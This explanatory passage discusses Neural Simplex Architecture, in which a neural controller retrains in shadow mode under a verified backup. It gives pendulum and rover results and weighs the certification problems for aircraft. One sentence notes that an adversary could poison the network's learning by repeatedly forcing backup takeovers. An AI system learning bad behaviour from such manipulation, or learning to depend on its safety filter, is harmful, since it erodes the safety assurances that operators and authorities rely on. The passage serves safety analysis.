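*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way for a network to learn during operation. When the verified backup takes over, the network keeps running in "shadow mode". At each time step it proposes a command that the vehicle does not carry out, and a simulation predicts what the command would have done. A training algorithm penalises dangerous proposals, rewards useful ones and adjusts the network's weights. The backup returns control when the vehicle is far enough from danger, or when a simulation of the retrained network predicts that the backup won't need to take over again soon.

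The penalty was essential in tests with an inverted pendulum. The researchers first replaced each dangerous command during training with a safe one from the backup, and trained the network on the replacement. These networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own dangerous commands never did. Even for frozen releases, developers who train an agent behind a safety filter should penalise it for needing the filter, or it may never learn to avoid the limits.

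The researchers then retrained a simulated rover as it drove towards a target among 12 obstacles. They tested four versions of its network without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points.

| Retraining updates | Runs that would have needed the backup | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
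| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The final network was much better than the first. Three million more steps of ordinary training improved the first network less than these 71,000 updates did, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met. But the rover was trained and tested on the same obstacle course, and Phan and colleagues left statistical bounds on the improvement for future work.

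The improvement was also uneven. After 20,000 updates, more runs timed out, and the average reward was about 9 per cent worse than at the start. An aircraft that learned this way could spend part of its service flying worse than when the authority approved it.

In principle, the safety proof still holds as the network changes, but it does not solve the authority's other problems. The rover's network changed about 71,000 times in the equivalent of two hours under the backup's control, and no engineer could review each version. Each jet in a fleet would also have its own network, so test results from one would be weak evidence about another, and investigators could not reconstruct an accident unless the jet had saved its network's weights.

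An enemy could also influence what the network learns by repeatedly forcing the backup to take over, because the network learns only while the backup is in control.

Human pilots also keep learning after they qualify, and they don't have to recertify after every flight. Costello and colleagues describe a military pilot's qualification as a matter of trust, in which a commanding officer vouches for the pilot's judgement in unplanned situations. The comparison with pilots is a fair argument against requiring a complete review of every small change to a network. But a pilot who learns a bad habit still has most of the skills that the officer observed, whereas a training update can change a network's response in situations the update wasn't meant to affect.

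Collecting the shadow-mode data in flight and retraining on the ground would be safer. Developers could combine data from the whole fleet, discard flights in which an enemy might have manipulated the agent, and submit one frozen release for testing. The jets could not learn within a mission, but they would all fly a version that the authority had seen, and crews could go back to the previous version if the new one performed worse.
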